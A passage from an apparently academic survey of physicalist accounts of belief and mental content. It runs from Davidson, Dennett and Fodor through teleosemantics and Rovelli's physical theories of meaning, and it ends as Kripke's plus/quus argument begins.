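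If Bealer is right, reports of thought have a distinctive logic, but a reductionist could still explain it. A computer can store the number 2 without calculating the seventh root of 128, which is also 2. The stored numeral and the instructions for finding the root are different physical states with different effects. If beliefs are internal states with parts, equivalent beliefs could differ in the same way. Substitution fails in reports of such states because the reports depend on how someone represents a thing as well as on which thing it is.

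### Irreducible, unscientific or false

Even if Chisholm was right that nobody can translate "believes" into physical terms, it doesn't follow that physicalism is false, although many readers have inferred this. An a posteriori identity, like that of water with H2O, needs no translation.

Quine drew the opposite conclusion in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist translating an unknown language from what its speakers say and do. When a rabbit runs past, they say "gavagai". The linguist could translate this as "rabbit" or, by adjusting other translations to fit, as "undetached rabbit part". Quine argued that rival translations could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact would make one of them correct. A belief report also puts someone else's state into the reporter's words, so it is indeterminate in the same way. Davidson's *Mental Events* notes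 that Quine took the irreducibility of intentional language and the indeterminacy of translation to be closely connected.

Quine therefore recommended a double standard. A strictly scientific description should mention only the physical constitution and behaviour of organisms, but in everyday life people should go on talking about beliefs because they can't manage without them. This position is coherent, but a lack of translation is a poor reason for excluding a concept from science. Money, Fodor's example, has no useful physical translation either, and few people conclude that economists should stop mentioning it. Quine's case depends on indeterminacy. If two reports of a person's belief conflict and nothing about the person favours either, the difference between them has no place in science.

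Paul Churchland went further in 1981, arguing that there are probably no beliefs. He regarded everyday psychology as a theory, with laws such as "people who want something tend to do what they believe will get it". He argued that this theory has made little progress since ancient Greece, explains almost nothing about sleep, learning or mental illness, and fits badly with neuroscience. He expected neuroscientists to drop beliefs as chemists had dropped phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly release. This position, eliminativism, rests on the theory's faults rather than on the failure of translation, just as phlogiston theory was wrong because burning things release no such substance.

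A common objection is that eliminativism refutes itself, because anyone who asserts it believes it. Churchland compared this to arguing that critics of vital spirit must be wrong because they would be dead without it. The comparison shows that the objection assumes its own conclusion. A better objection is that everyday psychology predicts behaviour extremely well over the range where people use it. Churchland accepted this, and Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, quotes him calling it "a marvelous intellectual achievement". Everyday psychology's failure to explain sleep is a reason to think it is incomplete, but much weaker evidence that a person who ducks a thrown brick had no belief about the brick.

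### Davidson's anomalous monism

Davidson held that belief has no physical definition, that it is real, and that mental events are physical events. He called this position anomalous monism, "anomalous" meaning "not subject to laws". Davidson began with three principles:

1. At least some mental events cause physical events or are effects of them.
2. Where one event causes another, a strict law covers the two events.
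3. There are no strict laws by which anyone could predict and explain mental events.

These principles look inconsistent. If wanting her coat causes the woman to rattle the door, the second principle requires a strict law that the third seems to rule out. Davidson's solution is that an event has causes and effects however we describe it, but falls under a law only when we describe it in certain terms. In a 1963 paper, he gave the example of a hurricane, reported on page 5 of one newspaper, that causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of another. The event reported on page 5 caused the event reported on page 13, though no law connects events described by the newspaper pages that report them.

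Davidson used these principles to argue that mental events are physical events. Let m be the onset of the woman's desire and p the movement of her hand, and suppose that m caused p. By the second principle, some strict law covers m and p under some description. By the third, the law can't describe m in mental terms, and he held that only physical theory supplies strict laws. So m has a physical description, which makes it a physical event. We can conclude that the desire is some event in her body, but not which one. The argument applies only to mental events that have physical causes or effects.

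Most of the argument concerns the third principle. Davidson observed that attempts to define beliefs by behaviour fail systematically. If we say that a man believes there is life on Mars if he answers "Yes" when someone asks him, we must add that he understands English, that he meant to answer, and so on without end. This resembles the case of Jones and his aunt, but Davidson drew a different lesson. He allowed that some complicated physical predicate might happen to be true of exactly the people who have a certain belief, but denied that we could ever have reason to treat the match as a law.

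He explained why by comparing belief with length. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third. If measurements showed otherwise, we would suspect that a rod had bent or that the test was bad, because without this principle there would be no such thing as length. Belief also depends on principles of this kind, but they are standards of rationality. We can't attribute beliefs to someone one at a time, because each has to make sense alongside her other beliefs, her desires and her actions. Someone can be inconsistent up to a point, but if nothing she appears to think fits together, we have no grounds for saying what she believes. Physical theory applies no standard of rationality to the events it describes, such as the firing of a neuron.

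Suppose a scientist proposed a strict law that anyone in brain state B believes the bank is closed. Ava is in state B, but she is taking a cheque to the bank and tells a friend that it is open until five. By the standards we use for beliefs, she thinks the bank is open. If the scientist insists that being in state B means she believes it is closed, Davidson would say that the scientist has changed the subject and is using "believes" as a name for a brain state.

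Davidson also ruled out laws that contain only mental terms, because too many non-mental things affect the mind. "People who want something behind a door usually try the door" is a useful generalisation, but adding more psychological detail will not remove every exception, because something like a falling brick can always prevent the attempt.

The reductionist's best reply is to make B much larger. It could include Ava's whole brain, her history and her surroundings, so that her trip to the bank and her remark to the friend would no longer be surprising. Davidson accepted that the mental supervenes on the physical, so some state this complete would guarantee her belief. But a generalisation about such a state would probably have only one instance, and would not help predict anyone else's beliefs. Davidson also admitted that nothing he could say about irreducibility deserved to be called a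 proof.

Another reply is to accept the standard of rationality and include it in the definition. Lewis suggested in 1974 that a person's beliefs and desires are, roughly, those that best make sense of all the physical facts about him. If "makes sense of" can be defined exactly in terms of consistency, evidence and choice, then the rules for attributing beliefs are mathematical and contain nothing foreign to physical vocabulary. But Davidson thought that interpreters must keep adjusting their theory of a person as evidence comes in, guided by an ideal of rationality that no fixed scheme captures. The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone could write down the whole standard, which the comparison with length doesn't settle.

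Davidson's proof of identity also has a weak point, because it treats m as one event with two descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* reports de Pinedo's (2006) objection that Davidson isn't entitled to count events independently of how we describe them, because he also holds that mental and physical descriptions must meet different standards.

### Whether the desire does any work

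Kim argued that anomalous monism makes mental properties causally irrelevant. If causes bring about their effects under strict laws, and strict laws mention only physical properties, then the woman's desire has its effects only because of its physical properties, and its being a desire *for her coat* makes no difference. Fred Dretske's example of a soprano whose singing shatters a glass illustrates Kim's worry. The words she sings have a meaning, but the glass shatters because of the pitch and loudness, and would have shattered if the words had meant something else.

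The objection is especially awkward for Davidson, because he had relied on causes to distinguish rattling a door to get a coat from rattling it to annoy the neighbours. That distinction would matter little if what a desire is for never affected what it causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* discusses similar complaints from other critics as "the epiphenomenalism objections".

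Davidson replied in "Thinking Causes" (1993) that causation is a relation between events, and that events don't cause things in virtue of some of their properties and not others. If the desire is the physical event that caused the rattling, then the desire caused it. This answers the charge that mental events do nothing. But the soprano's singing is also a single event, and we can still sensibly ask whether its pitch or its meaning mattered. Davidson added that, because of supervenience, a change in someone's mental properties requires a change in her physical properties, which can change what she does.

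Kim considered this insufficient. He argued that if the physical properties are enough to produce the movement, the mental property adds nothing unless it is itself physical. He concluded that physicalists must either reduce mental properties to physical ones or deny that mental properties have effects.

His argument seems to prove too much, since it also casts doubt on whether the properties of computer programs make a difference. In the program for the counter game, changing the stored number changed the move, but moving the number elsewhere in memory did not. That is a good reason to say the number makes a difference, even though voltages are enough to produce the move. A similar test could show that the object of a desire matters. If the woman had wanted an umbrella from the hall, she would have left the door alone, while small differences in the neurons that realise her desire might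 not have changed what she did. The soprano's words fail this test. Davidson could give this reply, but it suits functionalists better, because it treats the desire as a state with a definite causal role.

### The Martian and the Game of Life

Daniel Dennett holds that a believer is anything whose behaviour one can predict reliably and in detail by taking the intentional stance. Someone who takes this stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do what serves those wants. Dennett contrasts this with the physical stance, which uses the laws of physics, and the design stance, which assumes that a thing will work as designed.

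In *The Intentional Stance*, Dennett imagines a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle but has never heard of beliefs. The Martian and a human listen as a woman answers the telephone. Her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner, and she asks him to buy wine on the way. The human predicts that within the hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian needs an enormous calculation to make the same prediction, following the car along every road and the driver into the shop and back, so the human's success looks like magic to it.

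Dennett thinks the Martian is missing something real, namely that countless other motions of the particles would have led to the same dinner. The husband could have taken another road or gone to another shop. This shows that physical prediction alone doesn't reveal the pattern, but it doesn't show that physical vocabulary can't express it. A patient enough Martian could repeat the calculation for many slightly different starting points and notice how often the car arrives with a bottle.

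Dennett later defined a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every element. For example, a picture might have 900 dots in ten rows of ninety, with each row repeating ten black dots and ten white ones. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but the rule "ten black, ten white" is much shorter. If ten of the dots are wrong, the rule plus a list of exceptions is still shorter, because ten bits are enough to specify the position of any one dot. A random picture has no description shorter than the dot-by-dot list.

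He applied this to the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. The game takes place on a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two will stay as it is, and any other cell will be off. For example, if the only cells on are three in a horizontal row, the middle one has two neighbours on and stays on, while the end ones have one each and go off. The cells directly above and below the middle one have three each and come on, so the row becomes a column. At the next step it becomes a row again.

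This rule is the whole physics of the Life world, so Hempel's dilemma doesn't arise there. The rule has no term for motion, but one arrangement of five cells, the "glider", reappears one cell further along the diagonal after every four steps. Anyone can define a glider by listing the arrangements it passes through. Larger arrangements can work as computers. By one estimate, a self-reproducing machine that includes a universal computer would take up about 10^13 cells, and a screen showing it with millimetre cells would be about three kilometres across.

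Such a machine could play chess. Someone who knew only the rule could predict it perfectly, but would have to update trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps for each move. Someone who recognised it as a chess player could look for White's best move and translate the answer back into gliders. This prediction might be wrong, since the program may play badly or stray debris may wreck the machine. Dennett thinks the reduction in computation more than justifies the risk of error, and that we accept the same trade-off when we predict that a person will duck.

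Critics object that if having a belief is a matter of how someone can usefully describe you, then your beliefs seem to depend partly on the describer, as Richard Rorty thought. Dennett invites the objection by saying that a pattern is by definition a candidate for recognition. He answers that a pattern exists in a record if there is a description shorter than the record, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Creatures with different senses may notice different patterns, but the patterns were there already. The definition also excludes Putnam's stone, because matching the stone's states to a game requires a minute-by-minute list that is no shorter than the record it describes.

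This is a good answer to the charge that beliefs exist only when someone attributes them, but it doesn't guarantee that there is always one right attribution. Dennett describes two people who bet on the next item in a series, one using a simple pattern with many exceptions and the other a complicated pattern with few. Both do better than chance, and he sees no need to say that only one has found the real pattern. If two interpreters of the same person were in this position, there might be no fact about which of their reports was true, much as Quine thought.

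Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern in behaviour comes from matching structures in the brain, so successful prediction is not enough. His view and Dennett's differ over a machine that looks up every chess move in a vast table. The machine is as predictable as one that searches ahead, so on Dennett's view it is trying to give checkmate. On Fodor's view, whether it is trying depends on what is happening inside it.

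Dennett has compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which physicists use all the time though nobody can touch them. The comparison suggests that beliefs can be reduced to physics more fully than he claims. A centre of gravity has an exact physical definition, as the average position of an object's parts, each counted in proportion to its weight. Real patterns also have a mathematical definition, since the length of a description is a number. But we still lack a way to pick out the patterns of *belief* without using intentional terms. These are the patterns captured by describing something as a rational agent, so defining them requires an exact account of rationality. Some computer scientists have begun to supply one for simple agents, but Davidson thought nobody could complete it.

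## Meaning: causal, biological and thermodynamic definitions

The woman at the locked door believes that her coat is inside, so presumably something in her brain stands for the coat. A physical definition of "stands for" would supply much of what the definitions of believing lacked. Several philosophers have proposed such definitions since the 1970s, and some physicists have done so more recently.

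These definitions exclude signs whose meaning people have agreed on, such as a red octagon for "stop". Smoke and tree rings have what Paul Grice called natural meaning, which needs no agreement. Colleen's spots mean that she has measles, whether or not anyone has noticed them. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that natural meaning can't be false. If the spots mean that Colleen has measles, then she has measles, whereas anyone can say "Colleen has measles" when she is well. Beliefs need no agreement either, but they can be false, as the sentence can. A good test of any definition is therefore whether it allows a state to mean that something is so when it isn't.

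### Dretske's condition and the shrew at dusk

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske stated his condition for carrying information in terms of probability:

A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if the probability that s is F, given r, is 1.

He required a probability of 1 because he thought information should survive copying. If each of ten successive copies has a 0.9 chance of being accurate, the chance that all ten are accurate is about 0.35. His original version also mentioned what the receiver already knows. For example, an empty left hand tells you that a coin is in the right hand only if you know it is in one of the two. Because knowing is intentional, a reductionist has to replace this clause with "channel conditions", the background circumstances in which the signal is reliable.

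Suppose mice usually cause a certain state, M, in someone's brain, but this time a shrew causes it. We would like to say that M means "mouse" and that the person has made a mistake. But if shrews cause two of every hundred occurrences of M, the probability of a mouse, given M, is 0.98, and M would need a probability of 1 to carry the information that there is a mouse. M carries only the information that there is a mouse or a shrew, which is true. Anything else that causes M can be added to the list in the same way, so M is never mistaken. This is the disjunction problem, which Fodor made famous in 1984.

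Dennis Stampe suggested in 1977 that only normal conditions count. Twelve rings in a stump mean that the tree lived for twelve years if the weather was normal, even though a tree may add no ring in a terrible year. Similarly, M could mean "mouse" because perhaps only mice cause it in good light. But mice cause M by way of an image on the retina, which is also present in good light, so M might equally mean "mouse-shaped image". Fodor also asked why M should keep its meaning when the light fades. If only mice cause M at noon but shrews also cause it at dusk, these causal facts seem to give no reason to prefer noon.

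### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution compares the causal laws with one another. M means "mouse" if:

1. it is a law that mice cause M,
2. other things, such as shrews, sometimes cause M too, and
3. shrews would not cause M if mice didn't, but mice would still cause M if shrews didn't.

If the woman learned to tell the animals apart, mice would still cause M but shrews would not. Fodor thought that if mice stopped causing M, shrews would stop too. A mistake is then an occurrence of M whose cause can produce M only because something else can. According to *Asymmetrical dependence between causal laws does not account for meaning* (1998), Fodor wanted to explain why meaning is "robust", in that M still means "mouse" whatever causes it. His conditions allow for error, and they mention only laws, causes and what would happen if these were different.

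Critics have called the account circular. The obvious reason why shrews cause M only if mice do is that the thinker *takes* shrews for mice, and taking something for a mouse is what the theory was supposed to explain. Fodor can answer that his conditions mention only the dependence, not the reason for it. This is logically fair, but it is doubtful that the dependence exists if we describe the case physically. Both animals cause M because they are small, grey and furry, so if mice turned bright orange, they might stop causing M while shrews went on causing it. To get Fodor's result, we have to imagine breaking the link between mice and M in a way that changes what M means, and we can't identify that way without already knowing what meaning is.

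*Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* argues that Fodor can't consider only hypothetical thinkers who satisfy his conditions, because we also need to know whether the laws about actual thinkers depend on one another asymmetrically. Fodor claimed only that his conditions are sufficient for meaning. Even if he is right, he has shown that a physical thing can mean something but has not explicitly defined meaning, which would also require stating the necessary conditions.

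### Functions and failure

A damaged pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Biological functions therefore allow for failure, which a probability of 1 rules out. "Teleosemantic" theories use functions to explain how a mental state can be wrong.

Most teleological theories of meaning rely on selected functions, which are close to Wright's condition for goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) quotes a definition that the philosopher Karen Neander gave in 1991. In simplified form, an organ's function is to do whatever earlier organs of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors to reproduce and so caused natural selection to favour that type. The definition mentions only causes, inheritance and history. An earlier version of the entry reports that Neander and Alex Rosenberg argued in 2012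 that one can sort organs into types without knowing their function in advance, by tracing a lineage of organs through inheritance and dividing it wherever selection for an effect starts or stops. They were replying to the concern that the definition is circular, because a heart too deformed to pump blood seems to count as a heart only because of its function.

Dretske proposed in 1986 that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into oxygen-free sediment, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. Dretske had been looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", and this appears to be an example. But the magnets helped the bacteria's ancestors find oxygen-free sediment by indicating the direction of the local magnetic field. If indicating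 that direction was the magnets' function, they still performed it under the bar magnet and made no mistake.

To solve this problem, Dretske required that a creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. Its state would then have no fixed list of nearer causes, such as magnetic fields or patterns of light, that it could represent instead. But this would imply that innate perception is never wrong, which is hard to believe. He later seems to have dropped the requirement.

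### What the frog's signal means

Frogs snap at small, dark things that move past them. This is how they catch flies, but they will also snap at a moving pellet. A signal in the frog's brain triggers the snap. Teleosemanticists disagree about whether that signal is false when a pellet causes it.

Ruth Millikan, who has done more than anyone to develop the approach, begins with how the rest of the organism uses R. In her terms, R passes from a "producer", the visual system, to a "consumer", the mechanism that controls the tongue. Her condition is roughly this:

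The consumer of a representation R is the system that uses it. R means that p if and only if p is the state of affairs that R must match for its consumer to perform its function in the way that led selection to favour such consumers.

In a simpler example, a beaver that slaps the water with its tail makes other beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the splash means danger. It can mean danger even if most splashes are false alarms, because Millikan requires only that splashes coincided with danger often enough to be useful. Similarly, the tongue mechanism fed the frog's ancestors only when R coincided with food, so R means that there is food, and it is false when the frog snaps at a pellet.

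On Neander's account, R means that C is present if selection favoured the visual system for producing R in response to Cs. Responding to something requires being sensitive to it as a cause. No frog's eye has ever been sensitive to nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured the system for responding to it. R therefore means that something small, dark and moving is present, and a pellet makes R true. R can still be false, for example when a frog with brain damage snaps at the experimenter's hand. To rule out light and retinal images as the content, Neander adds that the system responded to these as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round.

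Manolo Martínez argued in 2013 that the content is the natural kind that explains why small, dark, moving things are so often nutritious. In the frog's surroundings, that kind is roughly *fly*. To separate all three contents, we need a second case, such as a small beetle that the frog could safely eat.

| Content of R | Defender | When a pellet causes R | When an edible beetle causes R |
|---|---|---|---|
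| There is food | Millikan | False | True |
| There is something small, dark and moving | Neander | True | True |
| There is a fly | Martínez | False | False |

Fodor thought that selection could not decide between such contents. If the small, dark, moving things in a frog's pond are all and only the flies, then snapping at flies helps the frog exactly as much as snapping at small, dark, moving things. Neander can reply that explanations are intensional, like the explanation of why the hydrogen tank exploded. R may occur because something is small and dark rather than because it is a fly, even if the two properties always go together.

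This is a good reply, but it leaves a harder problem, which Neander pointed out. Several of the fly's properties help explain why selection favoured the frog's visual system. The fly's size and colour explain why R occurred, and its being food explains why the frog survived. The history includes both, so each theory needs a further rule to decide which is the content.

Each rule has strange consequences. Paul Pietroski imagined colour-blind creatures, the kimu, in which a mutation produces a brain state B in response to red. Kimu with the mutation enjoy B, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, B means that there are no snorf around, yet a kimu would walk up to a red flag even in a crowd of snorf. Millikan accepts this result, but it is easier to believe that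 B represents red, as Neander's theory implies. Neander's theory, which she intended only for perception, can't apply to a thought about tomorrow, because tomorrow has never caused anything.

Even for perception, critics dispute the clause that rules out light and retinal images. Peter Schulte has replaced it with an appeal to perceptual constancies, such as the way white paper looks white in both sunlight and lamplight. Lance Balthazar's more recent *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, which PhilArchive lists as forthcoming in *The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, challenges this approach with evidence from colour constancy itself and from the chemistry of colour.

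One could also say, as Dennett does, that there is no fact about which of these things the frog's signal means. This is plausible for frogs, which behave the same way whichever content we choose, but much less plausible for people. Someone who climbs a hill to look at red flowers and someone who climbs it to escape a predator want different things, and would act differently if the flowers were in the valley. In a discussion of *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan objects that neither informational nor teleosemantic theories pick out contents this precise. Whatever physical relation a brain state has to cows, it also has to undetached parts of cows, as in Quine's rabbit example. Selection doesn't distinguish the two either, because no animal ever met a cow without meeting its undetached parts.

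David Papineau's theory suits people better because it starts with desires. He defines the content of a desire as the effect for which natural selection or learning favoured it, and the content of a belief as the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires behind them. If the woman tries the door because she wants her coat, her belief is true if the coat is inside and false if she left it on a train. But success also depends on her other beliefs, such as her belief about which room this is. Papineau therefore gives conditions for whole sets of beliefs, and works out the content of each belief by comparing the sets that contain it. Success also depends on things she may have no beliefs about, such as gravity and oxygen, and it is unclear how to keep these out of the content of her belief.

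### Swampman and concepts without a history

In 1987, Davidson imagined particles in a swamp coming together by chance to form an exact physical duplicate of him. This "Swampman" goes home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to discuss philosophy. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. None of his organs has a selected function, so on the standard teleosemantic theories he has no beliefs or desires.

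Most people find it very hard to accept that Swampman has no beliefs. Millikan and Neander reply that our intuitions about him are wrong. There cannot be water without H2O, though in 1700 it was natural to think there could. Likewise, if science shows that beliefs are states with a certain kind of history, Swampman cannot have them, however natural it is to think he does. Papineau more modestly allows that Swampman might have beliefs, and claims only that in the actual world beliefs are states with selected functions.

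Papineau's reply abandons explicit definition, which must cover possible cases as well as actual ones. Schulte objects that it also abandons reduction. This seems right if reduction requires identity, because if a belief could exist without any history, being a belief is not the same property as having a selected function. Millikan and Neander's reply preserves the identity but faces an objection about explanation. Brain states of the same kinds as Davidson's will cause Swampman to look for Davidson's coat wherever Davidson would have looked. If Davidson's belief about the coat explains what he does, it is odd that Swampman's matching state should explain his behaviour without being a belief.

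Some philosophers avoid the problem by defining functions without history. Bence Nanay says, roughly, that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman's eyes would then have functions as soon as he existed.

Many human concepts also lack a history of selection. Nobody's ancestors reproduced more because they thought about carburettors or quarks. Quarks are everywhere, so noticing them could not have given anyone an advantage. People can also have desires that may be entirely new, such as wanting to bury a broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree. Teleosemanticists can say that such thoughts consist of simpler concepts that do have a history. Millikan adds that new things can derive functions from whatever produces them. An octopus may take on a pattern that no octopus has shown before, but the pattern has the function of hiding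 it against the rock it is on, because selection favoured the mechanism that makes such patterns. A mechanism for learning to recognise kinds of things could similarly give a new concept its content. This is a reasonable explanation of how a child can acquire a concept of an animal that her ancestors never met, but it is far from a theory of "quark" or "democracy".

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) offers a broader account, in which a system has representations if it meets three conditions. It must produce some outcome robustly, in response to different inputs and in different circumstances. The outcome must have been "stabilised" by natural selection, by learning, or by having helped that individual survive. The system must also produce the outcome by means of internal states that correlate with things in the world or are arranged in a way that corresponds to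 them. A state represents, roughly, the condition that explains how it has helped to produce the outcome, and it is false when that condition is absent.

Because survival counts in Shea's theory, Swampman should begin to have representations once his internal states have kept him alive for a while. Some plants may have them too. The theory excludes a plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes, but may include one that also closes them when the light changes. Tyler Burge objects to all such theories, arguing that attributing representations to plants and bacteria explains nothing that a description of their chemistry doesn't. The objection is important because the best reason to accept any of these theories would be that it shows what attributing content explains.

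### Information that a system needs in order to persist

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) define correlations between a system and its environment as meaningful to the system if it needs them to keep existing. Their definition doesn't rely on selection, history or designers.

Let X be the state of the system and Y the state of its environment. To measure how far the system still exists after some time τ, they use a "viability function", which they take to be the negative of its entropy:

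V = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x at time τ. V is high if the probability is concentrated in a few states and low if it is spread over many. A living thing can be in only a tiny fraction of the states open to its atoms. By one estimate, there are about 2^46,000,000 times as many ways to arrange the atoms of an *E. coli* bacterium as there are ways that make up a living one. A system whose entropy is high is therefore almost certainly dead.

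The correlation between X and Y at the start is their mutual information,

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

which is zero if the two are independent. To "scramble" it, one keeps the probabilities of the system's states and of the environment's states but makes them independent, replacing p(x, y) with p(x) p(y). One then lets both run on until time τ and sees how much viability the system has lost. Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate this with birds that remember where they have stored food. If we swapped the birds between forests, many would starve. If we swapped rocks between fields, they would last just as long as before. Hurricanes would too, if we moved them to other warm seas.

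A bird may also have a great deal of information that makes no difference to its survival. To separate this from the rest, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble only part of the correlation. They use a function φ that groups states of the environment together, so that the system keeps its information about which group the environment is in but loses any information about which member of the group it is. The amount of meaningful, or "semantic", information is

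min I(X; φ(Y)), over all φ that leave V unchanged.

In words, it is the smallest amount of correlation that the system could keep without any change in its viability.

Their main example is a simulated agent in a row of five places, with food in one of them. It starts in place 3, knows where the food is, and moves towards it. It eats as soon as it is within one place of the food, and dies if it goes too long without eating. Since all five places are equally likely, the agent has log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of information about the food. But if the food is in place 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat at once, so it doesn't matter to its survival which of these is correct. The best φ therefore puts 2, 3 and 4 in one group, with probability 3/5, and leaves 1 and 5 on their own, with probability 1/5 each. The semantic information is

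(2/5) log₂ 5 + (3/5) log₂ (5/3) ≈ 0.93 + 0.44 = 1.37 bits.

The other 0.95 bits are meaningless to the agent. Scrambling everything would reduce its viability by 22.1 bits, about 9.5 times the information it loses. This ratio has a physical interpretation because thermodynamics sets a minimum amount of work for acquiring one bit. At room temperature, that minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is tiny compared with the energy in a hamburger that one bit could help an agent find by telling it which of two places to look in.

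This definition is in physical and mathematical terms, but whoever applies it has to choose the boundary between system and environment, the length of τ, the initial probabilities and the viability function. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that the scientist chooses the viability function, and suggest making some of the other choices more objective by looking for the boundaries, times and probabilities that give the most semantic information. A definition can be acceptable even if it needs such choices, since speed also depends on a choice of reference frame. But the result is what a state means *to the system* only if the choices are the right ones. Negative entropy, for example, is a viability function that doesn't distinguish between a person who survives and one who turns into a rhinoceros.

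### Whether staying in existence can stand in for meaning

Kolchinsky and Wolpert think their theory explains misrepresentation, because information can have a negative value. They simulated a second agent that also knows where the food is but moves away from it. Its information lowers its viability by 13.7 bits. However, this agent isn't mistaken about where the food is, since it has exactly the same 2.32 bits of information as the first agent but uses them badly.

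People's beliefs can also help or harm their survival regardless of whether they are true. A firefighter who knows which house is burning goes into it, and would probably live longer if someone scrambled her information and sent her to the wrong address, so her true belief has negative value for her survival. Conversely, a man who falsely believes that some poisonous berries are cursed may live longer because he doesn't eat them.

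The theory also assigns each state a "semantic content", which is the probabilities of the environment's possible states, given that state, once the meaningless correlations are removed. For the agent in the row, being set to go to place 2 has the content that the food is in 2, 3 or 4, with equal probability. Now suppose that the agent's information is occasionally wrong, so that it is sometimes set to go to place 1 when the food is in place 5. The content of that state is then that the food is probably in 1 but possibly in 5. The content therefore allows for the unlikely cases in which the food is in 5. This is the disjunction problem again, with "probably a mouse, possibly a shrew" in place of "a mouse or a shrew".

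The physicist Carlo Rovelli makes a closely related proposal that deals with error better. Rovelli (2016), in *Meaning = Information + Evolution*, starts with a purely physical notion of correlation. If one system can be in N₁ states and another in N₂, but the laws or circumstances allow only N₁₂ combinations, they have log₂(N₁N₂) − log₂ N₁₂ bits of information about each other. The two ends of a compass needle can each be north or south, but only two of the four combinations are possible, so each end has one bit about the other. Such correlations are everywhere, and Rovelli calls one "directly meaningful" for an organism if scrambling it changes the organism's chance of survival. If P is the probability that the organism's entropy passes the threshold of death, and P̃ is the same probability after scrambling, the significance of the correlation is

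M = P̃ − P.

Suppose food is scarce and equally likely to be on a bacterium's left or right. The bacterium dies in 10% of cases if it swims towards the food, and always dies if it swims away. A bacterium that always swims towards the food has P = 0.1. Scrambling sends it the wrong way half the time, so P̃ = 0.55 and M = 0.45.

Rovelli derives the truth conditions of the bacterium's internal state from what the state makes the bacterium do. A state that makes it swim left means that the food is on the left, because swimming left helps only if the food is there. If the food is on the right, the state is "not true". A state can therefore be wrong on a single occasion, without any appeal to history. This is close to Papineau's account of belief, with survival in place of satisfying a desire, and it has a similar weakness. Swimming left also helps only if there is no predator there, and it is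 hard to believe that the state means "food on the left and no predator".

Rovelli's formula doesn't include evolution, although his title mentions it. The formula compares chances of survival, and he uses Darwin's theory to explain why there are so many organisms with useful correlations. Swampman would therefore have meaningful information as soon as he could see a car coming. *Does purely physical information have meaning?* (2020), a comment on Rovelli's proposal, notes that Claude Shannon's information theory, which Rovelli uses, measures information but doesn't define it. M is also only an amount, and two beliefs could make the same difference to a person's survival while being about different things.

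Reading a newspaper rarely saves anyone's life, so Rovelli also counts a correlation as meaningful if it improves the chance of acquiring directly meaningful information later. This may explain why people care about news, but it doesn't explain why one sentence means that a minister has resigned and another means that it will rain. Rovelli claims to have found only the first link in a chain from physics to the mind, and says the rest depends on brains, language and society.

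He also worries that correlation depends on how things *could* have been, since two red objects aren't correlated merely because both are red. He answers that all of physics describes what is possible, so this doesn't make the definition any less physical, a point he repeats in *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024). But he concedes that people may impose the space of possibilities on nature. If so, the definition would depend on minds, and so would much of physics.

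### Definitions and discoveries

Dretske's condition, Kolchinsky and Wolpert's formula and Rovelli's M are all explicit definitions. Dretske's defines when one thing is a perfectly reliable sign of another, and the other two define when a correlation matters to survival, but none of them defines what a belief means. They have trouble with error, and contents made up of probabilities are also too coarse. No correlation with the world could distinguish believing that one has two shoes on from believing Bealer's equivalent claim about the seventh root of 128. A state also cannot correlate with the fountain of youth, since no environment contains one.

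Millikan and Neander claim to have discovered an a posteriori identity, not to have analysed the word "means", so it is no objection that an ordinary speaker would reject their conditions. But a claim of this kind requires evidence. Chemists could identify samples of water by the usual signs, such as taste and boiling point, and then find out separately what the samples were made of. To test teleosemantics in the same way, we would have to use the usual signs of meaning to establish what some states mean, and then check whether their selected functions match. Biologists know a good deal about the function of R in the frog, but there are no usual signs that could tell us whether R means "food" or "fly". A mechanic who thinks the carburettor is blocked can tell us so if we ask her, but nobody has traced the history of selection or learning that is supposed to give her thought its content.

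## Correctness: whether physical facts fix which answer is right

Theories that explain a frog's signal by what causes it do little to explain the meaning of "plus", because numbers don't cause anything. Yet few words have uses so clearly right or wrong. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke used "plus" to present an argument that no fact about a person settles what she means by a word. He had found the argument in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work and did not endorse it. If the argument succeeds, it threatens every physical definition of meaning, and of believing too, since beliefs also have content that can be right or wrong.

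### Plus and quus

Suppose that Ava has only ever added numbers below 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5 if she wanted to go on using "plus" as she always had. The sceptic suggests that by "plus" she used to mean a different function, "quus":

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Every answer Ava has ever given fits both functions. For example, 20 plus 30 and 20 quus 30 are both 50.

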